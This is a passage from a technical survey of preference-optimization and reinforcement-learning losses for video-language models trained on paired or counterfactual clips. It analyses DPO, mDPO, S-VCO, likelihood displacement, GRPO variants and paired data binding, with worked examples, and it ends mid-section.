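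Agreement between two judges gives some idea of how reliable each one is. When they disagree on whether to accept an item, one of them must be wrong. InternVL3 agreed with only 76.3% of Claude's decisions for *CounterVid*, so their error rates add up to at least 23.7%. Much of that agreement may be due to chance, since two judges that each accept 86% of items at random would agree about 76% of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without the acceptance rates.

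### Tests that would expose artefacts

A text-only baseline shows whether the wording of the answers reveals which one is preferred. The developer removes the clips, trains a model on the remaining text and measures how often it picks the preferred answer. Hsieh and colleagues tested captions this way using ready-made models, and Li, Wen and colleagues did the same for reward models. Poppi and colleagues report no such test, but the wording of their action captions is unlikely to reveal much about the labels, because each caption is correct for its own clip and serves as a wrong answer for other clips of the same scene.

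To check for artefacts in the clips, which a text-only baseline can't detect, a developer can train a classifier to pick out the altered or rejected clip from the clips alone. Accuracy near 50% would mean the classifier found no usable trace. High accuracy would show that a shortcut is available, but not that the video-language model uses it. Poppi and colleagues report no such classifier, but it should do badly at picking out their rejected clips, because the same clip can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another.

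The test would be more informative for DualityVidQA, where traces of editing can reveal the answer. Huang and colleagues found that training only on edited clips reduced paired accuracy on their test from 52.8% to 13.1%, and training only on real clips reduced it to 29.0%. Training on both raised it to 70.6%. The model could have improved by checking what happens in each clip or by detecting the editing. Huang and colleagues' test can't distinguish these explanations because its edited clips follow the same pattern as the training clips.

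Another option is to train on pairs from one generator and test on pairs from another. If the gain disappears, the model probably relied on traces of the first generator. Poppi and colleagues leave this test for future work. When they tried Ding and colleagues' method, they used either real clips or *CounterVid* clips as the preferred ones, and average accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points for each of three models. But the rejected clips were cropped or shuffled copies of the preferred ones, so both clips in a pair had the same origin, and generation traces could not have helped in either version.

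Zanella and colleagues trained with three generators in turn, but they did not test a model trained on one generator's clips with pairs from another. Gao and colleagues in effect did, and their model still used its shortcut. A model can therefore pass this test while relying on traces that many generators share. Pairs of unedited camera recordings, such as the robot-arm clips in Minimal Video Pairs, are a stricter check because a model can't use generation traces to tell the two clips apart.

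## Preference losses that use the pairs

The training loss limits what a model can learn, even from perfect pairs. Two clips, a question and two answers allow several comparisons, and each loss uses some of them. Most of these losses extend DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text-only models.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

Take a clip v, a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Before DPO, preference training usually had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model r(v, x, y), assuming that the chance of a judge preferring y⁺ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

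P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(v, x, y⁺) − r(v, x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

They then trained the answering model p to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and p_ref, a frozen copy of p. This divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, so a larger β keeps p closer to the frozen copy.

This problem has an exact solution, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, set out for language models in general. The best model p* multiplies each of the frozen copy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

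p*(y | v, x) = p_ref(y | v, x) × exp(r(v, x, y)/β) / Z(v, x)

The number Z(v, x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. DPO gets around this by solving the equation for the reward, which *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) also writes in this form:

r(v, x, y) = β ln(p*(y | v, x) / p_ref(y | v, x)) + β ln Z(v, x)

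Both answers belong to the same clip and question, so the last term is the same for both and drops out of the difference. Now put the model in training in place of p*. As before, let R(y | v, x) be the logarithm of an answer's probability under that model minus the same logarithm under the frozen copy. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded preference:

L_answer = −ln σ(β[R(y⁺ | v, x) − R(y⁻ | v, x)])

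The expression inside σ is the margin. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training can reduce the loss directly, without a separate reward model.

### Training with the images removed

The formula includes the clip but doesn't require R to depend on it. If the wording shows which answer is preferred, a model can increase the margin in the same way for every clip.

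In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this with still images. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs from the Silkie dataset, once with the images and once without them. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test in which GPT-4 grades answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

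However, training with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, and MMHalBench has just 96 questions, so the test could easily miss a small benefit from the images. Adding more preference pairs did not improve the DPO-trained model, which points the same way as the first result. The reward models of Li, Wen and colleagues lost little accuracy without images, which is stronger evidence that the text of ordinary preference pairs often reveals the preferred answer.

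### Comparing two inputs for one answer

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a preference between two images for the same answer. For clips, with v⁺ making the answer y true and v⁻ making it false, this is the video-side loss:

L_video = −ln σ(β[R(y | v⁺, x) − R(y | v⁻, x)])

The DPO derivation doesn't carry over to the video-side loss, although the two losses look alike, because Z(v, x) depends on the clip and no longer cancels. Adding the same bonus to the reward of every answer to one clip would leave the best model unchanged but change the difference in reward between the two clips. A model's probabilities therefore can't determine that difference. The video-side loss is better understood as a useful contrast between two inputs than as an estimate of which clip a judge would prefer.

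Like DPO, this loss depends only on a difference. Suppose the frozen copy gives an answer a log probability of −4.0 with either clip, and β is 0.7, the value Poppi and colleagues use. The table compares two possible results of training. Its last column gives the anchor, an additional loss explained below.

| | Log probability, right clip | Log probability, counterpart | Margin | Video-side loss | Anchor loss |
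|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correct answer gains | −3.5 | −5.5 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Correct answer loses | −5.0 | −7.0 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 1.10 |

In the second row, the log probability of the correct answer rises by 0.5 with the right clip and falls by 1.5 with the counterpart, so the margin is 0.7 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 1.4. In the third row, the changes are −1.0 and −3.0, which also differ by 2. The margin and the loss are therefore the same, but the probability of the correct answer with the right clip drops from 1.8% to 0.7%.

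Wang and colleagues observed that the probability of preferred answers often falls during DPO training. They therefore added the anchor, which involves only the preferred answer and the right input:

L_anchor = −ln σ(βR(y⁺ | v⁺, x) − δ)

mDPO sets δ to zero, so L_anchor is below 0.69 only if the answer has become more probable than it was under the frozen copy. The full mDPO loss is the sum of L_answer, L_video (with images instead of clips) and L_anchor.

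The anchor is only a penalty, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing the reward to be positive. In the example, the video-side and anchor losses start at a combined 1.39. Their sum falls to 0.75 if the correct answer gains probability, but it also falls to 1.32 if the correct answer loses probability. Training should favor the first result, but it can still produce the second if the first is hard to reach.

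### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces a preference loss while the average log probability of the preferred answers falls. The lost probability goes to other answers. This is harmless if those answers mean the same thing as the preferred ones, but they can also mean the opposite.

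They produced the effect with a single question and one-token answers. Each question asked a text-only model whether it agreed with a statement. They first gave the model a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred token, then used DPO to train it to prefer that token to another. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Preferred token's probability | Other tokens that gained |
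|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each token by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token. Suppose the state and the vectors are single numbers, with vectors of +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and each score is the token's number times the state. Increasing the state by 1 lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so "No" rises relative to "Never", as the training pair required. The same change raises the score of "Yes" by 1, so "Yes" rises relative to both.

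The analysis by Razin and colleagues generalises this to real vectors and longer answers. Training moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the two vectors are similar, what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite token. For longer answers, they measure similarity using the hidden vectors that the model computes while producing each answer. With H⁺ and H⁻ as the sums of these vectors for the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

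H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score means more similar answers and predicts more displacement. In a test on refusing unsafe requests, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the preferred answers were refusals. Removing the training pairs with the highest similarity scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers.

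That makes it doubtful that an anchor is enough, since it also works by supporting the preferred answer. Developers who use counter-example pairs can only partly follow the advice about distinct answers. They need similar clips but not similar sentences, so "He spills coffee" and "He waves" are better than two long descriptions that differ in one word.

Later work suggests the problem is not limited to short texts or training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data, and likewise attributes it to similar answers. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that video makes it worse because neighbouring frames repeat much of the same information. This is plausible, but it is not based on a measurement of the effect of repeated frames.

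Huang, Zhang and colleagues weaken the push against the rejected answer instead of adding an anchor. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for β times R of the preferred and rejected answers. Their loss is

L = −ln σ(r⁺ − αr⁻), with α = (r⁺ − τ)/r⁻, limited to values between 0 and 1

The target τ grows with the length of the two answers, and training treats α as a fixed number at each step. When r⁻ is negative, as it usually is, α is 1 until the margin reaches the target, so the loss is ordinary DPO. Beyond that point α shrinks, and training pushes the rejected answer down less while the preferred answer keeps its full weight.

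Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 preference pairs about images. They report that the preferred answers stopped losing probability and that the models generally did better than models trained on the same data with DPO or four of its variants. Other researchers can't repeat the comparison because the training data is private. The loss also still compares only answers, not images.

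One of Poppi and colleagues' results may be evidence of displacement in video models. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with Ding and colleagues' video-side method, which uses cropped and shuffled clips. The model's accuracy at describing an action freely fell from 55.1% to 32.9%, while its accuracy at choosing the action from a list fell only from 68.6% to 64.4%. Displacement would produce this pattern, because a free description competes with every other possible text, while a listed option competes only with the other options. However, two other models did not show this large drop, and Poppi and colleagues do not report the probabilities needed to tell whether displacement caused it.

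### Attending, rejecting and swapping roles

Wu and colleagues replace the single comparison between two images with two comparisons to the model's output without an image. Their method is called Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization (S-VCO). Let R(y | x) be the change in an answer's log probability when the model receives only the question. Written for clips, the two losses are:

L_attend = −ln σ(β[R(y⁺ | v⁺, x) − R(y⁺ | x)])

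L_reject = −ln σ(β[R(y⁺ | x) − R(y⁺ | v⁻, x)])

The first rewards a model for making the answer more probable with the right image than with no image, and the second for making it less probable with the wrong image than with no image. Both measure changes since the start of training. In Wu and colleagues' perplexity example, the caption's log probability with the dog image would have to rise by about 0.84 per token to match its log probability with no image.

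S-VCO then swaps the roles. The second image becomes the right one for y⁻, the first becomes the wrong one, and the same two losses apply. The full loss has four terms:

L_S-VCO = L_attend(v⁺, y⁺) + L_reject(v⁻, y⁺) + L_attend(v⁻, y⁻) + L_reject(v⁺, y⁻)

S-VCO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, because the output without an image can also change and so isn't a fixed anchor. If an answer's log probability falls by 2 with the right image, with the wrong image and with no image, the differences between the three stay the same. S-VCO does penalise a fall that is larger with the right image than without one.

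Poppi and colleagues' MixDPO is simpler. It adds the two losses for answers and clips:

L_MixDPO = L_answer + λL_video

Poppi and colleagues set λ to 1. Halving or doubling it changed average accuracy on their own test by at most half a point. The value of β mattered more. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was 68.0% with β at 0.5, 66.2% at 0.7 and 63.8% at 1.0. A smaller β requires a larger change in the probabilities to reach the same margin, so the model moves further from its frozen copy. They kept 0.7 rather than 0.5 because they had compared the values only on that test, and a model that moves further may lose abilities the test doesn't measure.

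MixDPO has no anchor, and both of its losses depend only on differences between log probabilities, so neither loss would change if the log probabilities of both answers fell by the same amount with both clips.

### A cue that both clips share

A small linear model makes it easier to see how these losses affect a shortcut. It is only an illustration, because the cues in large models aren't so neatly separated.

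In the kitchen example, suppose that an answer's score depends on two cues. The kitchen cue is 1 for both clips. The hand cue is 1 when the cook stirs and −1 when the cook lifts the pan. Each answer y has its own weight for each cue:

s(v, y) = a_y × kitchen(v) + c_y × hands(v)

First, let the scores take the place of R in the losses. The video-side comparison for "stirring" is then

(a_stir + c_stir) − (a_stir − c_stir) = 2c_stir

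The kitchen weight cancels. Training on this loss increases the weight of the hands but neither rewards nor penalises the shortcut.

For the answer-side losses, let A = a_stir − a_lift be the strength with which the kitchen favours "stirring", and let C = c_stir − c_lift be the corresponding strength of the hands. The comparisons between the two answers are:

Stirring clip: C + A

Lifting clip: C − A

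Training on the stirring clip alone increases A, which strengthens the shortcut. With both clips, a larger A raises the margin in one comparison by exactly as much as it lowers the margin in the other. The loss rises more in the second comparison than it falls in the first, so the total is lowest when A is zero. For example, with β = 0.7 and C = 0.5, the two losses add up to 1.51 when A is 2 and to 1.07 when A is 0.

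DPO complicates this result, because R measures only changes since the start of training. With DPO, the mirrored answer-side losses push the change in A towards zero, whereas a loss without a frozen copy would push A itself towards zero. If the frozen copy gives "stirring" a probability of 0.9 in every kitchen, its A is ln 9, or about 2.2. DPO on the mirrored pairs keeps A near that value and increases C until the hands outweigh the kitchen. The model then answers correctly for both clips, but it still answers "stirring" when the hands are out of view. This isn't necessarily bad, since "stirring" is the best guess if nine clips in ten show it.

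The cancellation in the video-side loss is also less exact in a real model, because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one. Suppose "stirring" and "lifting" are the only possible answers and C is 1. The table shows what happens to "stirring" when the kitchen favours it and when the kitchen favours "lifting" equally strongly.

| Kitchen's preference, A | Probability of "stirring", stirring clip | Probability of "stirring", lifting clip | Difference in log probability |
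|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 73% | 0.26 |
| −2 | 27% | 5% | 1.74 |

A video-side loss for "stirring" alone favours the second model, although that model answers "lifting" for both clips. When an answer is already probable with the right clip, the easiest way to create a large ratio between its probabilities with the two clips is to make it less probable with both. This is likelihood displacement again, now caused by the comparison between clips. The mirrored preference for "lifting" counteracts it, because its difference is 1.74 for the first model and 0.26 for the second. An anchor or an answer-side preference for the stirring clip would also help.

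### A cue that marks the altered clip

Wu and colleagues introduced the role swap to stop a model from rejecting images simply because they look edited. The same linear model shows when this should work.

Suppose the stirring clip is real and the lifting clip is altered. Add a third cue that is 1 for the altered clip and 0 for the real one, with a weight b_y for each answer. The two video-side comparisons become:

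"Stirring", real clip preferred: 2c_stir − b_stir

"Lifting", altered clip preferred: −2c_lift + b_lift

If a developer trains only on the first, the model can reduce the loss by making b_stir negative, without using the hands.

Suppose the developer trains on both comparisons and the bias is the same for every answer, so b_stir = b_lift = b. A negative b helps the first comparison and hurts the second by the same amount. If the hand cue is equally strong for both answers, the total loss is lowest when b is zero, so the symmetric loss removes the bias.

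But the two weights can also differ. If b_stir = −1 and b_lift = +1, both comparisons improve by 1. The model has then learned that altered clips show lifting and real clips show stirring, and this rule lowers the symmetric loss. Mirrored answer-side pairs have the same weakness. A bias shared by both answers cancels when the model compares them for one clip, but an association between alteration and "lifting" still lowers the loss.

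This example is also only an illustration, but it shows why swapping roles in the loss can't replace balancing the data. If lifting clips are altered as often as stirring clips, the association no longer predicts the answer. *CounterVid* comes close to this balance by using its synthetic clips in both roles. In Wu and colleagues' collection, the answers vary from pair to pair, so no single answer always goes with the edited image. A model could still learn a broader association, such as one between signs of editing and unusual combinations of objects.

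### What the parts of mDPO contribute

Wang and colleagues removed the parts of mDPO in turn and retrained Bunny on the same 10,000 pairs. The table gives the MMHalBench score and, for a second test called Object HalBench, the percentage of responses that mention an object not in the image.

| Training loss | MMHalBench score | Responses with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 2.11 | 43.0 |
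| Answer-side (DPO) | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| Answer-side and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| Answer-side and image-side | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| All three (mDPO) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The image-side loss contributes more than the anchor, but the two together add more than the sum of their separate gains. The anchor adds 0.08 points to plain DPO and 0.46 when the image-side loss is also used, possibly because the image-side loss makes correct answers less probable, as in the linear model, and the anchor counteracts this. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and the sizes of these differences are uncertain because there are so few questions.

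The choice of rejected image affected the two tests differently. Wang and colleagues' standard method is a random crop of less than 20% of the image. They don't make clear whether this is the part kept or the part removed, but they describe the result as lacking visual information, so it is probably the part kept. If Ding and colleagues' crops work the same way, they remove more than they seemed to, which would help explain why cropped clips worked well as rejected ones.

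When the rejected image was random and unrelated, the MMHalBench score was still 2.81. But 40.7% of responses on Object HalBench contained an invented object, about the same as without any image-side loss, compared with 27.0% when the crops were used. An unrelated image is easy to reject by its general subject, so training on it does little to make a model check individual objects.

Some of mDPO's improvement may come from more cautious answers. About half of its advantage over DPO on MMHalBench comes from one of the eight question types, questions that assume something false about the image. The score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. On AMBER, a third hallucination test, the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 58.9% to 37.7%. Part of this drop may be due to the model mentioning less, since the share of objects actually present that it mentioned also fell, from 74.1% to 67.4%.

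The effect was smaller on the larger LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its MMHalBench score was 2.19 before training, 2.14 after DPO and 2.39 after mDPO.

### Different losses on the same image pairs

Wu and colleagues compared several losses on their image pairs. The table shows each loss's average percentage change from the untrained model across nine measures, covering hallucination, visual detail, general ability, reading text in images and science questions.

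| Training loss | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on both images | not tested | −2.0 |
| DPO | +7.5 | +4.7 |
| mDPO | +1.4 | +4.7 |
| Attend and reject, one direction | not tested | +6.0 |
| S-VCO | +12.2 | +8.6 |

S-VCO did best on both models. Fine-tuning on the same two images with their correct answers made the model slightly worse, so the correct answers alone don't explain S-VCO's gain, and the contrasts probably do.

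The evidence for symmetry itself is weaker. S-VCO gained 2.6 points more than the one-directional version, but it also trained on an extra answer per pair. A fairer control would give the one-directional version twice as many pairs, so that both versions train on the same number of comparisons.

The exact order of the other losses is also not reliable. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Wu and colleagues trained mDPO with a learning rate ten times lower than the others to keep it stable, which may explain its small gain. For every method, they chose the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks they report. More than half of S-VCO's average gain on LLaVA-Next-Interleave-7B comes from two MMHalBench measures, because percentage changes in a hallucination rate are large.

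### Several rejected images at once

The video-side loss compares a preferred input with one rejected input. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, extended it to several, using the Plackett–Luce model, which gives the probability that one item ranks above all others in a set. If mᵢ is the margin over rejected input i, the loss is

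L = ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ))

With one rejected input, this is the ordinary video-side loss. If there is more than one, training concentrates on those that still have small margins. For example, if three rejected inputs have margins of 1.4, 1.4 and 0, their shares of the gradient are proportional to exp(−1.4), exp(−1.4) and 1, or about 17%, 17% and 67%.

This is useful if the third input is simply hard to distinguish. But if it is a false rejection, training concentrates on the worst label in the set. Ding and colleagues' weighting does the opposite and favours altered clips that already change the model's output.

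Li and colleagues chose three photographs from COCO, a large image collection, as the rejected images for each training item. They used CLIP and a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector down into a few active components, to describe how each candidate differed from the original. They favoured candidates with large, hard-to-reconstruct differences and avoided picking three that differed in the same way. For a picture of a fruit cake, the choices included other cakes and a plate of sandwiches. They combined the new loss with an answer-side loss and trained on about 5,000 preference pairs from RLHF-V.

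The table gives the average percentage change over nine measures, compared with no preference training.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, answers only | +21.1 | +3.9 |
| mDPO | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Three random rejected images | +22.2 | −0.4 |
| Three selected rejected images | +30.1 | +5.4 |

The comparison with mDPO is unfair to mDPO. Li and colleagues kept mDPO's original β of 0.1 but used 0.5 for their own method after finding that it did worse at 0.1. The comparison between random and selected images is better controlled and shows that the choice of images matters. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding three random images to answer-side training gained only about one point, and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it did worse than training on answers alone. Wang and colleagues likewise found no improvement from random images on Object HalBench.

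Li and colleagues found that adding three images worked better than adding one or two, while five brought no further gain and reduced scores on one test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse on all nine measures when they used the three photographs most similar to the original than when they used their own selection. Very similar photographs may include more false rejections, since the preferred answer could still be true of them and nobody checked.

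## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on pairs

If software can check the answer for each clip, as it can for a multiple-choice question, a developer can use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning instead of a preference loss.

### How rewarding correct answers can strengthen a shortcut

Most of the reinforcement learning methods below build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same clip and question, often eight or sixteen. Software gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of answer i measures how it compares with the rest of its group:

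Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. A penalty usually keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself.

The reward doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. In the kitchen example, where nine clips in ten show stirring, a model that ignores the frames and answers "stirring" with probability q earns an average reward of

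0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Training therefore pushes q towards 1 and strengthens the shortcut. With pairs, half the clips show stirring and half show lifting, so the average reward is 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 for every q. The model can get a higher average reward only by using the clip.

But a model with a very strong shortcut may learn nothing from pairs. If it always answers "stirring", all its answers to one clip are right and all its answers to the other are wrong. The answers in each group then get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The model has to answer "lifting" sometimes before training can reinforce that answer, which is one reason to fine-tune first.

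Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts*, found signs that training on CLEVRER, a collection of rendered clips of colliding objects, strengthened a shortcut. Some CLEVRER questions ask what would happen if a particular object were removed. In 74% of these training questions, the correct option describes something that also happens in the clip, so a model can answer correctly while ignoring the removal. The other questions require the model to work out an event that the clip doesn't show. After GRPO training on 1,000 questions of both kinds, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, fell from 73.9% to 63.1% on the harder kind and stayed stable or rose on the easier kind.

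The initial 73.9% may not reflect much reasoning, though. The untrained model scored only 44.7% on CLEVRER's single-choice questions of this type, most of which are presumably the easier kind. A model that favoured events absent from the clip would show the same pattern. If so, training may have replaced one bias with another.

### Steering away from a biased model

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy, VideoThinker, that uses no pairs. They first train a model only on the easier questions, without the usual penalty, so that it learns the shortcut thoroughly. They then freeze this biased model and train a fresh copy of the original on all the questions. Instead of GRPO's usual penalty, VideoThinker adds a bonus for moving away from the biased model:

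objective = reward term + β × KL(p ‖ p_bias)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the model being trained and those of the biased model. The table compares versions of the method on CLEVRER and on MMVU, a test of specialist knowledge about videos. All figures are percentages.

| Training | CLEVRER | MMVU |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Away from the model's own initial copy | 63.3 | 53.3 |
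| Away from VideoRFT-3B, another trained model | 75.4 | 53.1 |
| Towards the biased model | 74.3 | 52.6 |
| Away from the biased model | 79.1 | 56.8 |

Moving away from the biased model worked best, but moving towards it also beat GRPO by 9.4 points on CLEVRER. Avoiding the shortcut therefore can't explain the whole 14.2-point gain. The harder questions make up only 9.6% of the validation set that Wu and colleagues used for their diagnosis. If the single-choice questions have a similar mix, most of the gain must have come from questions that the shortcut answers correctly.

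Raising β, the strength of the bonus, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the CLEVRER score to 62.2%, below GRPO's. The biased model is often right, so a strong bonus also pushes the new model away from correct answers.

*CFPO* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. It rewards a model when the probability of its answer differs from the probability under a counterfactual policy, which represents the model after an intervention on the image. Neither bonus depends on whether the different output is correct, which a pair with two known answers makes it possible to check.

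### DNA-Train

Huang and colleagues built DualityVidQA from real clips and edited versions of them. Their method, DNA-Train (December 2025), trains a model on this dataset in two stages, starting with fine-tuning. Every batch contains equal numbers of real and edited clips, so that the model learns to recognise strange events without coming to expect them everywhere.

The reinforcement learning stage uses the pairs with shared questions. The model writes 16 answers for each clip and receives a reward of 1 for every correct one, plus a small reward for following the required format. The algorithm is DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

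Huang and colleagues then balance the influence of the two clips. Suppose a share R of the answers to one clip is correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is R and the standard deviation is √(R(1 − R)). The advantages are

Correct answer: (1 − R) / √(R(1 − R))

Wrong answer: −R / √(R(1 − R))

Ignoring signs, the average advantage measures how strongly the group affects training:

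S = [R(1 − R) + (1 − R)R] / √(R(1 − R)) = 2√(R(1 − R))

This signal is strongest when half the answers are correct and shrinks as the question gets easier or harder. DNA-Train multiplies each group's advantages by a factor that brings both signals to their mean. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, the mean signal is 0.8.

| Clip | Accuracy | Signal | Factor | Signal after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
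| Real | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| Edited | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

Huang and colleagues want this step to prevent a bias towards real videos, but in the example it gives the real clip more weight and the edited one less. The example is realistic, since in their test untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly on 91.7% of the real clips and 59.9% of the edited ones. Balancing favours the clip whose accuracy is further from 50%, so in practice it probably protects what the model already does well on ordinary footage.

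The balancing step contributes much less than the pairs themselves. Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's paired accuracy on the in-family test from 52.8% to 58.7%. Starting from that fine-tuned model, GRPO reached 74.6%, DAPO 74.8% and DNA-Train 76.8%. DNA-Train's lead over DAPO is about 12 of the 600 test pairs. It could be due to chance, because Huang and colleagues report only one result for each algorithm. DNA-Train also scored higher than DAPO on all five of their other benchmarks, though mostly by less than a point.

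Larger models gained little from the second stage. It added 18.1 points to the 7B model's paired accuracy, but only 0.8 to the 32B model's and 1.1 to the 72B model's. Huang and colleagues trained these models for 600, 60 and 20 steps respectively, so their results cannot separate the effect of size from that of shorter training.

### Training on only one side

Huang and colleagues found that paired accuracy dropped after training on only real or only edited clips, but scores did not drop on every test. The last column averages scores on four general video benchmarks (TempCompass, MVBench, TOMATO and TVBench).

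| Training clips | Paired accuracy, in-family test | EventHallusion | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8 | 33.5 | 53.1 |
| Real only | 29.0 | 29.4 | 52.1 |
| Edited only | 13.1 | 57.5 | 54.8 |
| Both | 70.6 | 49.0 | 54.9 |

The drop probably occurs because real clips teach a model to give the usual answer and edited clips teach it to give the unusual one, and either habit fails on one member of each pair. Separate accuracies for real and edited clips would test this explanation, but Huang and colleagues don't give them for this experiment. They also don't state which training stage the experiment used, and the results for both sides together match neither their fine-tuned model nor their final one.

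Training on edited clips alone gave the best score on EventHallusion, 8.5 points above training on both kinds of clip. If the benchmark's questions are mostly about events that defy expectations, a tendency to predict unusual events would be enough to raise the score. A model could then do better on a hallucination test while getting worse at telling real events from altered ones. The small gain on the general benchmarks suggests that the edited clips also taught the model something useful, so this tendency may not fully explain the higher score.

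Zhao and colleagues found a related imbalance between kinds of pairs. They trained InternVL2.5-8B separately on PriorPair's impossible events and its missing events, in which something expected doesn't happen, and then on both together. The table shows paired accuracy in percent.

| Training pairs | Tested on impossible events | Tested on missing events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 36.6 |
| Impossible events only | 26.0 | 29.3 |
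| Missing events only | 1.6 | 63.4 |
| Both | 40.9 | 61.0 |

Training on pairs with missing events or pairs with impossible events improved results on the matching test but reduced them on the other. Every pair contained an ordinary clip, so balance within pairs was not enough to prevent this. Adding the missing-event pairs to the impossible-event pairs improved results on impossible events, but part of that gain may come from having more training pairs.

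### Putting both clips in one update

Fine-tuning software usually adds up the gradients of several examples before it changes the model's weights. If it shuffles clips individually, the two clips in a pair often end up in different updates. The ordinary clip may then push the model towards "possible", and its counterpart may push it back in a later update.

Zhao and colleagues keep both clips in the same update, which they call paired data binding. Gradients that favour the same verdict for both clips can then largely cancel before the weights change. The researchers also train on three-part answers that describe what happens, explain it physically and then give a verdict. In the domino clip, for example, the answer mentions the gap between the ball and the dominoes before stating whether the ball knocked them over.

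They trained InternVL2.5-8B on the 660 training pairs and tested it on the other 168.

| Training | Three-part answers | Clips in one update | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | – | 13.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | no | unbound | 29.2 |
| Binding only | no | matched pairs | 34.5 |
| Three-part answers only | yes | unbound | 36.3 |
| Random binding | yes | two from the same category | 42.9 |
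| Full method | yes | matched pairs | 45.8 |

Random binding puts an ordinary clip and an altered clip from another pair into the same update. It accounts for most of the improvement over unbound training, and using matched pairs instead adds only five of the 168 test pairs. This suggests that balancing the verdicts in each update matters more than matching the scenes.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two clips in each pair, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.122 for matched pairs and 0.010 for random ones. They take this as a sign that matched clips provide more compatible training. But matched clips also have similar descriptions, so their gradients would probably be more alike even if the model learned nothing about the decisive difference.

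A test on IntPhys2's rendered scenes shows that a model can lose a bias without learning to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Before training, InternVL2.5-8B correctly judged 93.5% of the possible clips and 6.9% of the impossible ones. After training, the figures were 45.5% and 56.7%. The model no longer called nearly everything possible, but its overall accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%, which is close to chance.

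### Rewarding the pair as a whole

All the training on pairs described so far treats each clip's answer separately, even when both clips share an update. A developer could instead give a reward only when both answers are correct. If the model answers the stirring clip correctly with probability p and the lifting clip with probability q, and the answers are independent, the average rewards are:

Separate rewards: p + q

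One reward for the pair: pq

A model that ignores the clips has q = 1 − p. Separate rewards give it an average total of 1 out of 2, whatever p is. The joint reward gives it an average of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25 and falls to zero if the model always gives the same answer.

The joint reward also concentrates training on the weaker clip. Increasing p by a small amount raises pq by q times that amount, and increasing q raises it by p times that amount. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, progress on the lifting clip raises pq nine times as much as equal progress on the stirring clip. However, a model that never gets the lifting clip right receives no reward, even if it improves on the stirring clip.

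Du and colleagues avoid this problem in Counterfactual Relational Policy Optimization (CRPO) by adding a small joint reward to the separate rewards. CRPO also works when the correct answer to the second clip is unknown.

### Whether the answer should change

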